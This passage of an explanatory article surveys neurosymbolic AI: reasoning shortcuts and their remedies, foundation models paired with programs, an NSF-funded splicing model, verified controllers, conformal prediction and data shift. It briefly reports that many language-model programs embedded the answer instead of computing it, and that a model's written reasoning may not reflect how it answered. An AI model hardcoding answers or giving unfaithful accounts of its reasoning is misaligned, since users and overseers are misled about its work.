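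One remedy for shortcuts is to train on several tasks that use the same symbols in different ways. If the car's training also includes emergencies, in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, only 4 of the 27 readings remain possible. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in how they read the light when somebody is crossing, which doesn't affect either rule. This works well when a second task exists, but a decision tree for leaves doesn't necessarily have one.

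Another remedy is to label some of the symbols. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, point out that most systems of this type learn from the final answer alone, while DomiKnowS, one of the frameworks they compare, can also use labels for each symbol. Labels address the problem directly, but they require the labeling work that weak supervision was supposed to avoid. For leaf texture, the Prolific ratings suggest that experts would have to provide the labels, perhaps by examining the plant itself instead of a photograph.

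*On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIPPER, which gets more information out of images by assuming that those with very similar internal representations have the same label. Suppose two digits add up to 8, which allows nine combinations. If the first digit looks almost identical to one from a pair that adds up to 2, it must be 0, 1 or 2, and only three combinations remain. CLIPPER discards as many combinations as it can while leaving at least one for every training example. It raised accuracy by up to 48 percent for Scallop and 8 percent for ISED.

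Fewer combinations leave less room for shortcuts, but CLIPPER can't remove a shortcut that the network applies consistently. If a network always swaps the labels for pedestrians and red lights, similar images still get the same label. CLIPPER can also discard the true combination when the model that compares images rates different things as similar.

Marconato and colleagues also review ways to flag a system's shortcuts, such as training several networks and treating disagreement about a symbol as a warning. They conclude that finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling remains an open problem. If the program is wrong, better labels may lower the score, because correct symbols will then produce wrong answers.

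### Keeping the program and replacing the network

The position paper proposes keeping the program and letting a foundation model supply the symbols. Nobody trains the model through the decision tree, so there is no training pressure to distort the traits to fit the expected name. Its mistakes are therefore more likely to produce wrong answers, which people can trace. On one CLEVR question, Gemini with a program answered "rubber" instead of "metal", and the intermediate symbols showed that it had misjudged the material of a green cylinder.

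The program also improved Gemini's reasoning. On CLUTRR and CLEVR, accuracy stayed fairly steady as the questions became more complex, while Gemini with chain of thought alone did worse. The researchers accept that prompting won't suit every case. They recommend fine-tuning a foundation model when its original training data didn't cover the subject, and they see a use for small specialized networks where computing power is limited.

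On the leaf task, however, the program may have made Gemini worse. Gemini named 40.5 percent of the plants correctly when it had to use the tree. In a later experiment in *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025), the same model answered directly and got 60.2 percent. The test set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of almost 20 points fits the other evidence. Gemini can often recognize a plant even when it can't identify the traits the tree uses. The tree makes the reasoning easier to check but discards much of the model's knowledge.

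*Once Upon an Input* addresses how to choose the symbols and the program, a problem the position paper left open. In Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), a language model writes a new program for each question. The model first estimates how likely it is to solve the question with code. If the chances are poor, it answers by chain of thought. Otherwise it lists the relevant facts as structured data and writes a program that takes them as input. A language model and a code interpreter then check the program for faults and send it back for revision. One common fault is that the program contains the answer instead of computing it. This was true of more than half of Gemini's programs on suitable tasks with an older method that asks for code straight away.

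Stein and colleagues tested PIPS on 30 tasks. PIPS never produced a meaningful program for the leaf task with any of the three main models. It answered directly instead, so the system no longer included the traits or the tree.

### What a program adds when models reason well

OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 76.2 percent on CLUTRR and 76.9 percent on CLEVR in these tests without a program. Gemini with a program had scored 76.0 and 76.5 percent in the position paper. The set-ups differ again, but on these two benchmarks better reasoning seems to have produced about the same accuracy as a hand-written program. All of these models are far behind the best of late 2026, so the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are weak evidence about the accuracy gap today.

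Programs still helped o4-mini with long, mechanical work. Its accuracy rose from 28.1 to 63.1 percent on multi-step arithmetic and from 8.1 to 34.4 percent on tracking shuffled objects. Its accuracy fell from 55.0 to 41.9 percent on logical expressions made of "and", "or" and "not". Newer models may benefit less from this help too, or may write and run code without being prompted to.

The better argument for a separate program is that people can check it. A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. A program's answer does follow from the symbols and the code, although the symbols may be wrong. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that PIPS does not guarantee that the extracted facts match the input.

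The code can be wrong as well. One of their examples asks for the colour of a small shiny object "behind" a ball that is "to the right of" something else. The extracted data give each object a single coordinate, `x`, which the program uses for both "behind" and "to the right of", yet it still returns the correct colour, brown. This is the same kind of failure as a reasoning shortcut, except that the mistake is in the program. Anyone who reads the code can find the mistake, but PIPS writes new code for each question, so someone would have to check it every time. A botanist can check a fixed decision tree once, in advance, and then only has to worry about the traits.

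## Penn's part in the NSF Expedition, and what can be verified

Understanding the World Through Code, a project that NSF announced in 2020, aimed to learn the symbolic part of its systems from scientific data, whereas a person or a language model wrote that part in most of the systems described so far. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT led the project, which was funded through Expeditions in Computing, NSF's program for its largest computer science grants. His partners were at Penn, Caltech, Rice, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin. The six universities were to share $10 million over five years, according to UT Austin's *New Partnership Aims to Demystify Artificial Intelligence "Black Boxes"*.

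The team wanted computers to produce scientific models in code that looks like what scientists write by hand. It chose four fields: organic chemistry, RNA splicing, cognitive science and computing systems. *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science* (Sun, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at three of the partner universities, though none at Penn, gives as an example a short function that decides whether one fly is attacking another. The function calculates the direction from the fly to its target, and returns true if the fly's speed is above 2 and it faces within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of that direction.

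A person wrote this function, and researchers hope computers will find others like it. A biologist could dispute the speed limit or notice an error. The function calculates direction from the ratio of vertical to horizontal distance, which is the same for a target straight ahead and one directly behind, so a fly running away could count as attacking. The function is only an illustration, but the same error would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

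According to NSF's record, MIT's share of the money is $2,181,832 and covers April 1, 2020 to March 31, 2025. It is unclear whether NSF extended the project beyond that date.

Penn's investigator was most likely Osbert Bastani, an associate professor of computer science and member of the ASSET Center. The evidence is the funding statement of a splicing study he wrote with Solar-Lezama, which credits MIT's Expedition award to Solar-Lezama and a different NSF award, with a similar number, to Bastani. The announcements from NSF and UT Austin don't name Penn's investigators or connect Alur or Naik with the project. The 2023 Scallop paper credits other grants, so there is no good reason to call Scallop a product of this Expedition. Starting in 2012, Alur led ExCAPE, an earlier $10 million Expedition at Penn on tools that help people write programs, according to Penn Today and NSF's *Expeditions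 in Computing Awards*.

### Predicting how cells cut RNA

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA. It then cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. The cuts happen at splice sites. The letters right around a site don't identify it reliably, because proteins that attach to the RNA nearby can encourage or block a cut.

SpliceAI, a deep neural network that uses up to 10,000 letters of context, predicts splice sites very accurately, but its users can't easily extract the general features behind its predictions. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, built an alternative called SAM (Sparse Adjusted Motif). This is the study that Bastani and Solar-Lezama worked on together. SAM has three modules:

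- The splice site module scores each position using only the letters next to it: 9 for the start of an intron and 23 for the end. Alone, it finds about a quarter of the sites.
- The motif module marks where each of 79 human proteins is likely to attach. It starts from laboratory measurements of how strongly each protein binds to short pieces of RNA.
- The Aggregator combines the output of the other two modules and predicts the splice sites.

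The symbols in this system are statements such as "the protein TRA2A binds here". The Aggregator, which turns them into a prediction, is another neural network that the researchers treat mostly as an opaque box. A biologist can therefore read the binding sites but not the rules that lead from them to the prediction, so SAM is not a neurosymbolic program in the same sense as a Scallop program.

Gupta and colleagues used two restrictions to keep the binding sites close to known biology. On average, each protein may bind at no more than 0.18 percent of positions. Without this limit, the motif module could pass the whole RNA sequence to the Aggregator in coded form, and the Aggregator could learn splicing as a black box after all. The researchers calculated an upper limit on the information that gets through for each letter of RNA:

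$$\frac{H}{L} \le M\,[H(B(\delta)) + \delta\eta]$$

$M$ is the number of proteins, 79, and $\delta$ is the share of positions where a protein may bind, 0.0018. $H(B(\delta))$ is the information in whether a protein binds at a given position, and $\eta$ is the information in how strongly it binds. If $\eta$ is 2.8 bits, the limit is 79 × (0.0190 + 0.0050), or about 1.90 bits. A sequence of four equally common letters carries 2 bits per letter, so the formula rules out a perfect copy but little else. In one experiment, a network trained to rebuild the sequence from the binding sites got 59 percent of the letters right, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Some of this leakage is unavoidable, because a true binding site reveals something about the letters underneath it.

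The other restriction applies when SAM trains on splicing and adjusts the binding sites to improve its predictions. If the motif module selects 1,000 sites for a protein, all of them must be among the 2,000 that the laboratory-based model ranks highest. This makes symbol hallucination less likely, because training can't place a protein wherever it would help produce the right answer.

### Checking the symbols against living cells

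With the original binding sites, SAM found 67.2 percent of splice sites when it had to predict exactly as many as there were. In a separate comparison with faster training, adjusting the binding sites raised the figure from 65.3 to 78.6 percent. SpliceAI was still more accurate on the main test. On exons that evolved recently, which are difficult for every model, SAM did moderately better than the others.

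As the leaf task showed, a more accurate system may have less correct symbols. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues gave the adjusted binding sites to an Aggregator that had trained only on the original ones, and so could not have used any private code in the adjusted sites. Accuracy rose from about 68 to about 71 percent, so at least part of the improvement came from better binding sites. But this three-point gain is much smaller than the 13-point gain in the other comparison. The two experiments were set up differently, and the researchers suggest that an Aggregator trained on the adjusted sites makes better use of binding strength. This test can't rule out that some of the remaining gain came from information unrelated to binding.

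Laboratory data offer a more direct check. Biologists can map where a protein attaches to RNA inside living cells, and the researchers had such maps for 18 of the 79 proteins but hadn't used them to train SAM. The adjusted sites matched the maps better than the original sites did. To judge the size of the improvement, the researchers also trained models directly on the maps and treated their performance as the upper limit. By that standard, SAM achieved about 50 percent of the possible improvement in exons and 10 percent in introns.

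They also compared SAM with experiments in which biologists reduced the amount of one protein in a cell and measured how splicing changed. They simulated this in SAM by deleting all of that protein's binding sites. SAM predicted the direction and size of the changes better than chance, and its predictions were better with the adjusted sites than with the original ones. The comparison is imperfect because the real cells still had some of the protein, and other proteins may have compensated for the loss.

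These checks are stronger evidence than the ratings of leaves because they compare the symbols with physical measurements. However, they support only the claim that training on splicing made the binding sites more accurate on average, and a particular binding site may still be wrong.

A biologist can use SAM to investigate a single exon. Exon 54 of the gene DNAH14 has weak splice sites, which the splice site module misses but the full model finds. By deleting binding sites one at a time, the researchers traced this mainly to the proteins RBM41 and TRA2A, which bind inside the exon. In the gene SNAP47, the version with the original binding sites predicted an exon that doesn't exist. The adjusted version rejected it because of three other binding sites that discourage splicing. Gupta and colleagues chose these cases for clarity, so the cases don't show how often such explanations are right.

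A broader check covered 23 proteins from two families. Proteins in one family usually promote an exon's inclusion when they bind inside it, while those in the other usually suppress its inclusion. In SAM, 16 of the 23 behaved as expected. Results were similar with the original binding sites, so the Aggregator seems to have learned much of this biology without the adjustment. The researchers suggest that the method could help interpret genetic variants or design drugs that change splicing, but didn't test either use.

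### Controllers with proofs

SAM gives biologists something to read and test, but nobody has proved anything about its predictions. Alur and Naik include "verified robot planning" among the uses they foresee for neurosymbolic systems, and Bastani has worked on proofs of this kind. His *Research Statement* describes two learned controllers that come with a mathematical guarantee.

One is a decision tree that plays a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to return a moving ball. Bastani, Yewen Pu and Solar-Lezama published it in 2018. They extracted the tree from a trained neural network because a tree is much easier to analyse. Each path through the tree is a list of comparisons that ends in one action, for example "if the ball is to the left of the paddle, move left". Each path can be combined with equations for how the ball moves to give a set of inequalities. A computer can then search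 for any starting position from which the paddle would miss. If there is none, the tree is correct for every game the equations cover.

Bastani believes that this was the first such proof for a learned controller in a closed loop, where each action affects the next situation the controller must handle. The proof assumes that the equations describe the game correctly and that the tree receives the ball's true position and speed. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a toy game, where the programmer sets the rules and the program stores the ball's position and speed.

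The other controller, which Bastani published with Alur and colleagues in 2021, drives on roads of different shapes. It uses a separate small neural network for each type of road segment, such as a straight or a turn. The researchers proved that each network gets through its own segment safely and that the networks are compatible with one another.

Suppose a car that enters any segment within 20 centimetres of the centre of the lane always stays on the road and leaves that segment within 20 centimetres of the centre. (The figure is invented to show why compatibility matters.) The car then meets the same condition when it enters the next segment, so the guarantee extends to any road made of these segments, however long, and nobody has to verify each new road. The guarantee doesn't cover a junction that isn't among the segments, or a skid that the equations leave out.

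The road controller shows that researchers can prove useful things about neural networks, at least small ones with a precisely defined task. The symbolic structure helps by dividing an unlimited number of roads into a few cases that a computer can check.

Of these three projects, only the splicing study clearly received money from the Expedition. The Pong controller predates the Expedition by two years, and the road controller's funding is unclear.

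### Why perception is different

In Pong, "the paddle returns the ball" is easy to write as a formula. To prove that a network recognizes pedestrians, someone would need a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all others. Nobody has such a formula, so a proof of the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" covers only the pedestrians that the network detects.

Bastani accepts that no one can guarantee that a network will detect every obstacle. His alternative is conformal prediction, in which the network outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 95 percent.

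For a network that reads handwritten digits, a simple version works like this:

1. Collect 99 new images and label them correctly.
2. For each image, record an error score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct digit.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the threshold.
4. For a new image, output every digit whose score is at or below the threshold.

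If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct digit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the correct digit. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, though a poor network produces larger sets.

An unlucky choice of 99 images can still produce a threshold that is too strict. Bastani and colleagues therefore developed a version whose threshold also guarantees, with high confidence, that coverage will reach the chosen level for the particular images collected.

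The sets are convenient for ordinary programs. A robot's route planner can avoid every position where an obstacle might be, without handling probabilities. If the set contains the obstacle's true position and the planner is correct, the robot won't hit the obstacle.

Guarantees weaken when a program combines several predictions. Suppose a program adds five digits and each reader has 95 percent coverage. Each set misses the correct digit at most 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5 × 5 = 25 percent, and all five sets contain the correct digit at least 75 percent of the time. This calculation, called the union bound, holds even if the errors tend to occur together. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To guarantee 95 percent for all five with the union bound, each reader would need 99 percent coverage, which usually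 means larger sets.

The program must then consider every combination of one digit from each set. If the sets are {3, 8}, {1, 7}, {4, 9}, {0, 6} and {2}, there are 16 combinations and nine possible sums, from 10 to 32. The guarantee is valid, but an answer this vague may be useless. Bastani and colleagues are working on a general way to pass sets through programs with abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that calculates with ranges or sets of values instead of single ones.

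Coverage is also an average over all inputs. A digit reader with 95 percent coverage could include the correct digit 99 percent of the time for ones and much less often for eights. The sepsis system could similarly have good average coverage but poor coverage for an unusual group of patients.

The method is also harder to apply to systems like Scallop because it needs correct labels for whatever it covers, including the symbols. The leaf dataset can therefore support a guarantee about the species but not about the traits. Someone would have to label a sample of traits, though a few hundred examples might be enough. Those labels would also help expose symbol hallucination. If a network regularly confused pedestrians with red lights, the correct labels would get high error scores, which would raise the threshold and make the sets large enough for the problem to be obvious.

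### When the data shift

The reasoning behind conformal prediction fails if new inputs come from a different source than the labelled sample. Bastani gives the examples of a robot in a changing environment and a model moved to a hospital with different patients. The prediction sets still look the same, but they may contain the true answer much less than 95 percent of the time. Even a small change can matter, as Penn's test with noisy images showed.

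One way to detect a shift is to train another network to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it can do so reliably, the data have changed, but failure doesn't rule out a change that the network missed. This test needs no labels, so a hospital could run it before anyone knows which patients developed sepsis.

The same network can help correct for the shift. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of old and new patients and gives one old patient an 80 percent chance of being new. That patient resembles the new group, so the method gives their error score a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 when it sets the threshold. An old patient with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25. The threshold then reflects the mix of patients at the new hospital.

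This correction assumes that only the mix of patients has changed. If the new hospital records creatinine in different units, the same number represents a different level, and reweighting the old hospital's patients won't fix that. The method also can't account for types of patients the old hospital never treated, because it has no records of them to reweight. Bastani's group has developed separate methods for other kinds of change, each with its own assumptions.

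Proofs about controllers have a similar weakness, though they don't depend on a sample of data in this way. The road controller's guarantee applies only as long as the car behaves according to the equations, which it may not do on ice.

### A layered design for driverless vehicles

*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine proofs with weaker kinds of checking in a design for driverless cars, drones and similar machines. Ziyang Li, one of Scallop's creators, worked on it while at Penn, along with researchers from four other universities. The design divides both perception and planning into three levels. The top level consists of explicit programs, such as a route planner and a "scene graph" that lists the objects around the car and their relationships. Theorem provers and similar tools would check these programs. The lower levels, which combine sensor data and control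 the steering, contain neural networks. Engineers would test them in advance and monitor them while the car drives.

*NeuroStrata*'s contribution to verification is mainly a plan. In its one early experiment, which was about training, the researchers wrote descriptions of videos as logical formulas about what happens and when, then trained a network to produce scene graphs that matched those formulas. They report better results than existing methods on three datasets, but they haven't verified a complete vehicle.

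Zheng and colleagues write that the framework would provide formal guarantees at all three levels. That is too strong for the levels that rely on testing and monitoring, since a test covers only the situations tried and a monitor can catch only the faults it was programmed to detect. One of their proposed rules for the scene graph is that pedestrians and vehicles must not occupy the same space. A theorem prover could show that the program always enforces this rule. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the scene graph will omit that pedestrian and still satisfy the rule.
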